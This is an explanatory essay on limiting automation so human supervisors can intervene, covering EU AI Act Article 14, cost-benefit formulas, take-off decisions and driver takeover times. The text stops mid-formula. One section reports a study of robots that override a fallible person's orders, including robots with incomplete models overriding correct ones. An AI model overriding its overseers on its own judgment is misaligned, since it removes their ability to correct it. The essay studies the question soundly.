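# Limiting automation so that human supervisors can act, and what it costs in performance

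## What it means to limit automation for a human supervisor

Many automatic systems have a human supervisor who can correct or stop them, such as the driver of a car that steers itself, a pilot monitoring an autopilot, or a trader whose software buys and sells. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor changes, stops or replaces the machine's action. Intervening takes time, and a machine can easily act too fast or too forcefully for a person to manage it. Designers and regulators therefore sometimes impose an oversight limit, which is a restriction meant to let a supervisor intervene, even though the system could do more without it. Whether the limit is worth the lost performance depends on how the supervisor uses the chance to intervene.

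*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) traces the usual engineering approach to dividing work between people and machines to a list that Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control, with one column for what humans do well and another for what machines do well. A designer who follows such a list gives each task to whichever side is better at it. An oversight limit can conflict with this approach, because it may restrict a machine that is better at the task than the person supervising it.

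### Telling an oversight limit from other limits

A hospital might cap its delivery cart's speed at 6 km/h for several reasons. The cart's cameras may detect people only a few metres ahead, so that it could not brake in time at higher speeds. A better camera would then remove the need for the cap. Or the cameras and brakes may be good enough for 15 km/h, but a porter who watches the cart on a screen needs two seconds to notice trouble and press a stop button. In that time the cart covers 3.3 metres at 6 km/h and 8.3 metres at 15 km/h, and the hospital accepts no more than 3.5. In this case the cap is an oversight limit, because it depends on how quickly the porter reacts and a better camera would not change it. The cap might also come from a licence that covers only slow vehicles, or from the hospital's unwillingness to pay for a larger motor.

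We can classify a limit by asking what would have to change before its owner could drop it. Often, several things would have to change. Suppose a porter supervises an automated cart, and the porter's reactions allow 6 km/h, the cameras 8 and the motor 15. Removing the porter would raise the limit by only 2 km/h, because the cameras would still hold the cart to 8. Owners also have reasons to describe such limits selectively. For example, a maker that doubts its own sensors may prefer to present a speed cap as a concession to human control.

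Companies that use AI agents (programs, today usually built on language models, that plan and carry out tasks) have begun to write the distinction between capability and permission into their procedures. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil that rates each agent on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. An agent's permission level can't exceed its capability level, but the company can set it lower. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval first. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) had already argued in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision. They imagine an agent with the same model, tools and user request each time, and vary only how much it involves the user.

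Reviewers in the ExxonMobil scheme set permissions based on risk, including the risk that the agent will get things wrong. A low permission is therefore not always an oversight limit in the strict sense.

### Five forms

Oversight limits come in five main forms, and one system can carry several of them.

| Form | What the designer restricts | What the supervisor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Less speed | How fast the system moves, or how many decisions it makes in a minute | More time between the first sign of trouble and the harm |
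| Less control authority | The largest force, movement or change that the automatic control may command | The strength to overpower a wrong command, and a smaller error to undo |
| Delayed action | How soon the system acts once it has detected a need | A chance to act first, or to veto |
| Narrower operating conditions | The places, speeds, times and circumstances in which the system may run | Situations that the supervisor can understand and foresee |
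| Prior approval | Every action to which a person has not yet agreed | A decision on each case before anything happens |

Delayed action and prior approval can look identical on a screen, since both may ask a person a question, but they differ in what happens if the person doesn't answer. *Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), sets out a ten-level scale on which the two are adjacent. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a set time to veto before the computer acts. If the supervisor has left the room, a level 5 system stops working, while a level 6 system carries on unsupervised. A designer choosing between them has to decide which of these failures would be less serious.

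Approval is also no substitute for being able to undo a mistake. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on regulated uses, says that the design determines whether a human must approve an action, while whether anyone can reverse it depends on the action itself and how practical it is to roll back. A mistaken payment is just as hard to recover if a person approved it. Where reversal is easy, a designer may be able to drop the approval. Zheng and colleagues allow this at the middle level of their scale. They contrast a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-controlled archive, which people can roll back, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process, which they cannot.

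### Approving, watching and being on call

How much performance the system loses depends on the supervisor's job. If the supervisor must approve each action, the system can work only as fast as the approvals come, and it stops when the supervisor is absent. If the supervisor watches and can stop the system, it can act without approval, but its speed and strength must be limited so that the supervisor can still interrupt it. The danger in this second arrangement is inattention, because the system keeps acting when the supervisor is distracted, and people are poor at monitoring for long periods.

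A person whom the system calls when it fails reduces its performance the least in normal operation. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, a review of research on "meaningful human control", give the example of Waymo's driverless taxis. When a taxi meets a road closure or an accident, it requests help from a remote operator, and if no help comes in time it parks in a safe place. They put the rate of such requests in 2023 at 0.3 per thousand miles. This job has two requirements that the other two do not. The machine must detect that it is in difficulty, since otherwise it will not call anyone, and it must have something safe to do while it waits.

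Feng and colleagues make finer distinctions, describing the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent consults an approver only in high-consequence situations, and an observer's main control is an emergency stop. In both cases most actions go ahead without anyone's consent, so a promise of "human approval" means little unless one knows which actions need it.

### Four reasons, four tests of success

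The reason people give most readily for limiting automation is to let a supervisor catch the machine's errors. Algorithms can fail when conditions differ slightly from those they were developed for, whereas a human driver, as Crootof and colleagues put it, would steer around a kangaroo at night without ever having seen one. A limit set for this reason succeeds if the supervisor's caught errors (wrong outputs put right) outweigh the false overrides (right outputs replaced with wrong ones) by enough to make up for the lost performance, with each weighted by the harm at stake.

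A limit may instead exist to keep someone answerable. Liu and Xu adopt a condition from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must be able to understand what it can do, and how others may reasonably judge its effects and that person's part in them. After an accident, an investigator applies this test by looking for someone who knew enough and had the power to act differently. A supervisor could meet this standard without ever having corrected an output, but being named on a form is not enough. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2025 paper on how such arrangements fail, warns against scapegoating people for failures that were often out of their control.

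An organisation that installs a supervisor because the law requires one meets its goal once it can prove compliance, even if the supervisor catches nothing. The economist Johannes Walter complained to Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". The law can also discourage supervisors from overriding a system. Crootof and colleagues report a concern that once diagnostic algorithms become the standard of care, doctors who depart from their advice and turn out to be wrong may be liable for malpractice, and so doctors will learn to defer.

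The fourth reason to limit a machine is to preserve human skill, which the doctors would gradually lose by deferring to it. Feng and colleagues therefore favour agents that leave some tasks to their users, even tasks the agent could do. The natural test of such a limit is to switch the machine off and see how well the person manages. Error counts are a poor measure of it, because the limit can succeed even in a year when the supervisor corrects nothing and the machine might have done every reserved task better.

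Because the tests differ, a limit can pass one and fail another. Liu and Xu mention firms that try to avoid risk by making users sign and confirm every transaction an AI system recommends. The signatures may help the firm in a dispute, but they slow every transaction and don't improve accuracy if users sign without reading.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to make human oversight a general legal duty. Article 14 sets out the duty, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026.

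Providers, the firms that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, or do both. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. The people assigned to oversight must be in a position to:

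- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

Providers have to enable the items on this list only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 therefore sets no speed, delay or cap on force, and a provider can argue that a restriction would be out of proportion to the risk. The Act comes closest to demanding an oversight limit in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but creates no duties. *Recital 73*, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself",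 but only "where appropriate".

Article 14 does prescribe a form of oversight in one case, requiring prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A wide exception lifts the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

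These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

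### The dilemma, and the performance cost

The Act does not specify how much performance a provider should give up. Liu and Xu describe the difficulty as a dilemma. Highly autonomous systems commonly act faster than people can react, so effective supervision may require limiting the speed or scope of the machine's decisions to what a supervisor can handle, which makes the technology less valuable. The limit is also hard to set, because the human responds too late if the machine has too much latitude, but must step in so often if it has too little that fatigue and inefficiency follow.

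This is too strong as a general law. A stop button barely reduces performance until somebody presses it, and a speed cap of 6 km/h has no effect in a corridor so crowded that the cart never exceeds 5 km/h. Liu and Xu also endorse a framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman in which high automation and high human control are compatible. The dilemma arises when a person needs more time to intervene than is available, and its severity has to be measured.

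The quantity to measure is the performance cost: the difference between what a system achieves under an oversight limit and what the same system would achieve without it. For a measure on which more is better,

$$\text{performance cost} = P_{\text{without limit}} - P_{\text{with limit}}.$$

*P* may stand for speed, accuracy, output or the harm that the machine itself prevents, as when an automatic brake avoids a crash. The comparison holds everything else fixed, including limits that exist for other reasons. If the hospital cart's cameras already limit it to 8 km/h, the oversight limit lowers its top speed by 2 km/h. Harm that the supervisor prevents is counted separately, in the calculation of net benefit.

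Published figures seldom show how much human review changes a system's performance. Liu and Xu describe an eye-disease system in Britain's National Health Service that sorts retinal images, which nurses or ophthalmologists then review. Citing NHS data, they report 28 per cent fewer misdiagnoses than with purely manual diagnosis. Even if the figure is sound, it compares the machine and its reviewers with doctors working alone. Measuring how the review affects accuracy would require the machine's unreviewed results on the same patients.

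Research on AI agents tends to have the opposite gap. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs a task but not how it performs at a given level of user involvement. Feng and colleagues want researchers to measure capability and autonomy separately, partly through tests in which a user works alongside the agent. Scoring the person and the machine separately and then combining the scores would not fill the gap. Crootof and colleagues stress that putting a human into an automated system creates a new hybrid system with its own problems, which separate scores would miss.

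It is also hard to measure how a limit affects performance when an operator imposes it because it thinks the unlimited system too dangerous to run, since there is then no record of the unlimited system in service. Engineers have to get that data from simulators, test tracks or recorded cases, where they can switch the limit off without putting anyone at risk.

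## Deciding whether a limit is worth its cost

An organisation that has estimated how much a limit reduces performance still has to weigh that loss against what the supervisor achieves. Supervisors also make mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, describes effective oversight as reducing both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention adds.

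Let *e* be the machine's error rate and *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor catches. Let *f* be the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly replaces, and *D* the cost of delay or lost output per decision. Review pays only if

$$e\,c\,H_{\text{error}} > (1-e)\,f\,H_{\text{override}} + D,$$

where the two *H* terms stand for the average harm of a machine error and of a false override, in the same units as *D*. The left side is the harm that the supervisor prevents in an average decision. The right side is the harm that the supervisor causes, plus the performance cost.

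The inequality treats a caught error as harmless. It also applies only to limits meant to catch errors, not to those meant to keep someone accountable or to preserve a skill.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong. Its supervisor catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly replaces 3 per cent of the correct outputs. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions, excluding any harm from delay.

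| | Machine alone | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that stand | 50 | 30 |
| False overrides | 0 | 28.5 |
| Correct decisions | 950 | 941.5 |
| Total harm, if both mistakes are equally harmful | 50 | 58.5 |
| Total harm, if a machine error is five times as harmful | 250 | 178.5 |

Review lowers accuracy from 95 per cent to 94.15 per cent. The supervisor is about thirteen times as likely to replace a wrong output as a right one, but right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so the supervisor introduces more errors than they correct.

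Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a machine error does five times as much harm as a false override, the same review prevents 100 units of harm and causes 28.5, so it does more good than harm before we count delay. It breaks even when a machine error does about 1.4 times as much harm as a false override (28.5 divided by 20). If a false override costs a lender £100 and a machine error £500, review saves £7.15 per decision before we count delay, and the lender loses money if waiting for the reviewer costs more than that.

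The same supervisor becomes less useful as the machine improves. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the supervisor catches 4 errors in 1,000 decisions and spoils 29.7 correct outputs, so review does net harm even if each machine error counts five times as much as a spoiled output. With that weighting, the break-even error rate is about 1.5 per cent. An approval rule that was worthwhile when a company introduced it may therefore stop being worthwhile after a software upgrade, even if the reviewer's work hasn't changed. These values of *c* and *f* are illustrative, and a real decision needs measured ones.

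Reviewing fewer decisions can help. Suppose the machine flags 100 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, including 30 of the 50 errors. With *c* and *f* unchanged, the reviewer catches 12 errors and spoils about 2 correct outputs. Accuracy rises to 96 per cent, and only a tenth of the decisions have to wait. How much review a system needs therefore depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 per cent and the other 29.6 per cent.

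When a limit applies to speed or force, the supervisor may be present with or without it, and then only the improvement in the supervisor's success rate counts as the limit's benefit. The porter watching the hospital cart might prevent 60 per cent of impending collisions at 8 km/h and 90 per cent at 6 km/h. The improvement is 30 percentage points, so using 0.9 for *c* instead of 0.3 would triple the cap's apparent benefit. The cap also slows every trip, so the cart takes 120 seconds instead of 90 to travel a 200-metre corridor.

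### Catastrophic and correlated errors

An average error rate can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the earlier machine, with its 5 per cent error rate, also makes one catastrophic error in every 100,000 decisions. If an ordinary error and a false override each do one unit of harm and a catastrophic error does 10,000, the catastrophic errors add an expected 0.1 units of harm to each decision, twice as much as all the ordinary errors together. Review then reduces total harm, despite lowering accuracy, if the supervisor catches more than 8.5 per cent of the catastrophic errors. It does so comfortably if the supervisor catches 40 per cent of them, the same share as for ordinary errors, but at 5 per cent review increases total harm.

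So the decision depends on how often the supervisor would catch a catastrophic error, which can hardly ever be measured in ordinary operation because a trial of 100,000 decisions would contain one such error on average. The 40 per cent catch rate measured on everyday mistakes is poor evidence, because a catastrophic error may be glaring, or it may arise in a situation new to both the machine and the supervisor. An owner who could not survive a single catastrophe may also reasonably give up more to avoid it than its expected harm suggests.

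Correlation between the machine's errors has a different effect, which depends on whether the reviewer can recognise the mistake. Suppose a software fault produces the same mistake in every decision of a certain type. A reviewer with an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing each one has a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one of the first five. If the reviewer can then halt the system, review prevents nearly all the harm. But if the mistake looks right to the reviewer the first time, it will probably look right the next thousand times too, in which case the reviewer catches nothing.

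The supervisor's errors may also be correlated with the machine's. A radiologist who misreads 10 per cent of scans when working alone would catch 90 per cent of the machine's errors if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice a blurred scan is hard for both, so the radiologist is likely to catch fewer. Seeing the machine's answer can reduce that share further. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI assistance.

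Designers should tune the machine and its supervisor together. *Systems with Human Monitors* models an automatic alarm and a person who checks it as two noisy detectors whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, but in the model a different threshold is best for the alarm and the person combined.

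### Whether a person or a machine should respond

The inequality compares a machine under review with the same machine alone. A designer may also have to decide whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) offer a criterion for this choice, based on expected value, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It requires the prior probability of a failure, each candidate's probabilities of missing a real failure and of raising a false alarm, and the costs of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones.

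If we leave out the benefits of correct decisions, the expected loss for either candidate is

$$L = p\,m\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,a\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where *p* is the probability of a failure, *m* the miss rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. The candidate with the smaller *L* should have the job.

Suppose a person misses 20 per cent of failures and raises false alarms 0.1 per cent of the time, while a machine misses 2 per cent and raises false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the machine's expected loss is 0.012 and the person's is 0.021, so the machine should respond. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, the machine's expected loss is 0.010 and the person's is 0.003, so the person should respond. The choice changes because, when failures are rarer, the machine's extra false alarms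 do more harm than the extra misses it avoids.

Miss rates also depend on how long the person has to think. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed a case in which that time keeps shrinking. An engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, and the pilot must either abort the take-off or continue. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, and otherwise to take off and then make an emergency landing.

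The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and begin to close the throttles. The alert may be false. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and the pilot may hesitate. Inagaki noted in 2000 that inappropriately rejected takeoffs led to reports of overrun accidents every year.

His model includes false alerts, misunderstanding, hesitation, and costs that vary with the situation. It compares the expected loss, once an alert has sounded, when the pilot decides and when the computer does. Inagaki proved that neither should always have the decision:

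- Far below V1, the pilot should have authority.
- Almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

This is plausible because a delay becomes more dangerous as the aircraft accelerates. Early in the run, the pilot can take a second to check a doubtful alert and still stop. Close to V1, the same second may carry the aircraft past the speed at which stopping is safe. An oversight limit normally works by giving the supervisor more time, but limiting the computer cannot do that here because the runway's length is fixed. Keeping the pilot in charge at that point adds delay without giving the pilot the time needed for their judgement to be useful.

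Inagaki also considered helping the pilot decide faster. An "Engine failure" alert means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in experiments that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than the usual caution. But Inagaki reports that better displays alone could not match the accuracy that people and automation achieved when authority passed between them.

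### What obedience to a fallible person costs

A pilot who retains authority can overrule the computer even when the pilot is wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculate what such obedience costs in a simple model. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. Both want the same result, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features,

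$$R = \theta^{\top}\phi,$$

where φ lists the features and θ the weights the person gives them. The person makes mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to $\exp(R/\beta)$. Better actions are more likely, and a larger β makes the choice more random.

An obedient robot carries out every order. A second robot uses all the orders so far to estimate θ, and then takes whichever action scores best on that estimate. If a porter has sent a cart along quiet corridors forty times and then orders it through a crowded lobby, the second robot may conclude that the latest order was a slip. Milli and colleagues define the "autonomy advantage" as the expected extra value from the robot's own choice compared with following the order:

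$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{person's order})\right].$$

Milli and colleagues define a robot's advantage, Δ, as how much better it performs than a robot that always obeys. They prove that Δ is never negative for an ideal robot, which reasons correctly from an accurate model. Such a robot can always follow the person's order, so it departs from the order only when another action has a higher expected value. They also prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. In this model, Δ is the performance cost of requiring obedience, and it is positive whenever the supervisor is fallible. In the long run, the robot gains more by disobeying a more erratic person, though it takes longer to learn what that person wants.

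The result changes when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions and varied how many of the features that mattered to the person were included in the robot's model. A robot with missing features disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than an obedient one. Suppose the cart's model covers distance and crowding but omits noise. If a porter sends it the long way round a sleeping ward, the order will look like a mistake, and the cart will override it even though it contained the information the cart lacked. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than a fully obedient one.

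Milli and colleagues propose that the robot check its model before disobeying any order. For an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, it obeys everything and calculates what share of the orders its model would have led it to follow if each had been the first it received. With the estimation method they recommend, that share should be close to 100%, so a low share suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing from its model, and no worse when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

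The theorems assume that the robot and the person share a goal, so they do not estimate what obedience is worth when a machine pursues a different one. The main analysis also treats each decision as independent of the next.

### The case for limiting the machine first

People disagree about oversight limits partly because they expect different values for the terms in the inequality. A cautious designer starts from the fact that nobody knows *e* for a new system in untested conditions, or how bad the system's worst error will be. A supervisor may also notice something that the machine's model leaves out, and Milli and colleagues find that obedience can be better in that case.

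Setting a limit too loosely is a worse mistake than setting it too tightly, because the owner may discover it through an accident. A limit that is too tight reduces output, but the owner can relax it later. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework that matches oversight to risk, accordingly treats human review as essential in high- and medium-risk uses where an AI system cannot reliably make safe decisions alone.

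The argument is strong where errors are severe and delay does little harm. It is weaker in emergencies, where, according to the same framework, review may get in the way of a swift decision. Relaxing a limit that was too tight also does not always undo the harm it caused. Relaxing the restriction on an automatic brake next year does not help people who were in crashes this year. And if the supervisor would miss the severe errors anyway, the owner gives up performance without preventing them.

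### The case for letting the machine act

The opposite view is most persuasive when a person has no time to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a car whose computer notices that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that its own driver is not. The computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes. In either case it must first detect the danger and recognise that the driver is doing nothing. A warning then helps only if the driver responds:

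$$P_{\text{warning}} = P_{\text{danger detected}} \times P_{\text{inaction detected}} \times P_{\text{driver responds}}.$$

Automatic braking removes the last factor. With illustrative probabilities of 95, 98 and 70 per cent, a warning prevents 65 per cent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 93 per cent. Restricting the computer to warnings so that the driver stays in charge would reduce the share of these accidents prevented by 28 percentage points. However, the computer's errors are more harmful when it can brake, since a needless warning annoys the driver but needless braking may cause the car behind to hit theirs.

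In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change they were trying to make, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. The computer never misjudged the situation in these experiments, so drivers might be less accepting of a real system, which can make mistakes. As a compromise, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest stiffening the steering wheel, so that the driver can still change lanes by steering harder.

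Letting people decide when they need help is also only a partial answer. The systems engineer William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, observed that someone with the capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid.

Matt Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, extends the case to office decisions. In *The red flag for AI?* (2026), he compares routine human review to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. He accepts that an AI system can repeat one error at great scale, but thinks that testing before release, live monitoring and automatic cut-outs control that risk better than a person checking every decision. He would also use a different AI model as a reviewer. He makes an exception for the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual,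 where he thinks a human should be able to hear from the person affected and change the outcome.

Palmer offers no measurements, but arithmetic supports part of his case. If a fault affects every decision, a reviewer who checks one decision in fifty and notices the error in 40 per cent of those checks will find the fault after 125 decisions on average, while delaying only 2 per cent of decisions. Sampling offers little protection against a single catastrophic decision, which has a 98 per cent chance of going unchecked. An AI reviewer also has a catch rate and a false-override rate, and will be of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

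### The case for avoiding the middle

A third position holds that the worst arrangement is a machine that does most of a task while a person stands by to do the rest. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) review some forty years of research on how people work with automation and propose a "cliff-edge" principle. Under this principle, designers should hold automation back and keep the person in active control until the machine can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then move to full automation in one step.

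They argue that people come to depend on almost-reliable automation, so they are unprepared when they have to step in. They also get less practice, yet must take over in the situations where the task is hardest. Research on vigilance supports their claim that people are poor at monitoring for long periods. If they are right, making a machine more capable can lower *c* by more than it lowers the harm from *e*, so the combined system gets worse as the machine improves.

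Young and Stanton exempt sub-tasks that need little conscious thought or that exceed human limits, such as stability control in cars. The exemption matters because some intermediate arrangements do well. In Inagaki's take-off model, passing authority between pilot and computer works better than giving it permanently to either. Inagaki also describes a simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant. The expected completion time was shorter when operators had a set time to veto each automatic step than when their approval was required or they were informed afterwards. Young and Stanton could reply that aborting a take-off close to V1 is a sub-task beyond human limits, so the machine should do it. But then their principle depends on how a designer divides up the task, and it gives little guidance on how to do that.

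The harder difficulty is that holding automation back forgoes any benefit from adopting it early, as Young and Stanton acknowledge. They think it will probably be several decades before automation can drive with no human fallback. They also accept that the argument for adopting imperfect automation early has some statistical merit, and cite models in which vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

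They give two answers. One is that the forecasts may leave out the harm that people do when they supervise automation badly. This is a fair objection to forecasts about cars that need a supervising driver, but it doesn't apply to forecasts about cars that need none. A driverless car that crashes somewhat less often than people do would still fail the test of perfect reliability, even though nobody in it has to be ready to take over. Young and Stanton's evidence supports waiting until the machine can do without a human fallback, not until it is perfect.

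Their other answer is to use the same sensors to inform drivers instead of replacing them. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, could display the gap or warn that it is closing, while the driver controls the speed. This would recover some of the lost safety, but a warning still depends on the driver's response, as Inagaki and Sheridan's model shows. Young and Stanton also cite a concern that drivers given enhanced vision might change their behaviour enough to cancel the benefit.

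To justify the wait, they would need to show that manual driving with better information causes less harm than partial automation with real, inattentive drivers, and that the difference outweighs any lives lost by delaying driverless cars. Their review estimates neither the difference in harm nor the lives lost. The wait also doesn't have to last until a machine can drive everywhere. A company such as Waymo can automate a smaller task by restricting where its driverless taxis operate, with no driver who must take the wheel within seconds.

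## Setting a car's speed limit by the time a driver needs to take over

When a car relies on its driver to take over within seconds, its safe speed may depend on how long the driver needs. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. The driver may read a book or write emails but must take over when the car requests it. The car can predict some takeovers, such as one before a motorway exit, but it may have to request others suddenly because a sensor has failed. Under Level 2 assistance, by contrast, the driver has to watch the road throughout.

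Takeover time is the time from the takeover request until the driver is in control of the car. At 130 km/h a car travels 36 metres every second, so if the designer relies on the driver to deal with a hazard, the car must either detect it from far away or have its speed limited.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 129 studies. On average, drivers took over sooner in urgent situations and when they had taken over before in the same experiment. They also responded sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or doing a task that occupied their eyes. Age made no consistent difference.

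Drivers' takeover times vary widely. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review by Liang (2025), cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases. The mean times of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In another 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang finds no consensus on a single takeover time that would suit every situation.

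Some of this variation arises because researchers give drivers different amounts of warning. Drivers with more warning generally take over more slowly but do it better, so a short takeover time may only mean that the driver had to hurry. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compares several studies of warning times. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another found the best overall reactions at six seconds, and a third found that drivers were most aware of their situation with 16 to 30 seconds.

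*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment that gave drivers seven seconds' warning to take over. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, drivers did a memory task while travelling along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. After an unpredictable 30 to 60 seconds, the car signalled them to take over because of a collision ahead. At that speed, the car covers 194 metres in seven seconds. Braking to a stop at a moderate 4 m/s² takes 96 metres, so a driver who brakes at that rate has to begin within about 3.5 seconds. A driver who brakes harder or changes lanes can start later.

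### Slow drivers and poor control after takeover

An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would fit within those 3.5 seconds, but a designer also has to protect drivers who are slower than average. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) caution that the meta-analysis used mean times, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

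*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of 30 drivers, found a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62. If the times followed a normal distribution, about a quarter would exceed 3.5 seconds and one in a hundred would exceed 4.6. The real distribution probably has a longer tail of slow reactions, because a driver can be many seconds slower than average but only a few seconds faster.

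In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were also highly correlated. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to widen the gap between average and slow drivers. A fixed safety margin of, say, two seconds may be enough for an alert driver but not for someone using a phone. Experiments may understate the problem, because volunteers expect a request to take over within minutes, whereas a driver on a real motorway may not have had one for months.

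A driver can also respond quickly and then drive badly. In the study of 30 drivers, neither the time gap to the vehicle ahead nor that vehicle's acceleration significantly affected how soon they reacted, but both affected a separate measure, "takeover control time". A designer who looked only at reaction times would have missed this effect. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review, lists fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation among the many influences on how well people control the car just after taking over.

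In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation looked up and operated the mode switch sooner. But awareness added little to the prediction of takeover time, which depended more on the driver's spare mental capacity. A quick first response can therefore be misleading, because a driver who looks up promptly may still be too mentally occupied to take control.

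Evidence from real roads is harder to compare with these experiments. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studies takeovers from Level 2 assistance. Drivers often start these takeovers themselves, so there is no request from which to measure takeover time. The study instead compares when the driver first acted with when the assistance switched off. It also cites earlier work showing that takeover time alone is a poor guide to safety, because the quality of a takeover depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation.

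Designers should therefore allow enough time for a slow driver to take over and steady the car. Even then, the driver will not have that time if the car issues its takeover request too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations beyond the limits of their automation. One issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds.

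### Calculating a speed cap

Suppose a car detects a stationary obstacle at distance *R*. It continues at speed *v* for a response time *T*, and then brakes at a constant rate *a*. It travels *vT* before braking starts and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it stops in time only if

$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R.$$

The highest speed that satisfies this condition is

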